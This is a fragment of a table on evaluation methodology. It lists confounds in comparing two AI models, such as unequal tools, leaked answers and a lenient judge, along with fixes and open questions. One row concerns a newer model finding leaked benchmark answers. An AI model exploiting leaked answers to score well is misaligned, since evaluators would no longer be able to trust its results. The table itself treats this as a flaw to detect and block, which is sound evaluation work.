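| The newer model had better tools | Give both the same tools and limits, or use a shared fixed corpus | Whether the gain would be the same with other tools or on the live web |
| The newer model found leaked answers | Block known copies and check both models' logs | Whether undiscovered copies remain |
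| The judge was more generous | Grade both models' saved answers with one judge | Whether that judge favors one model's style |
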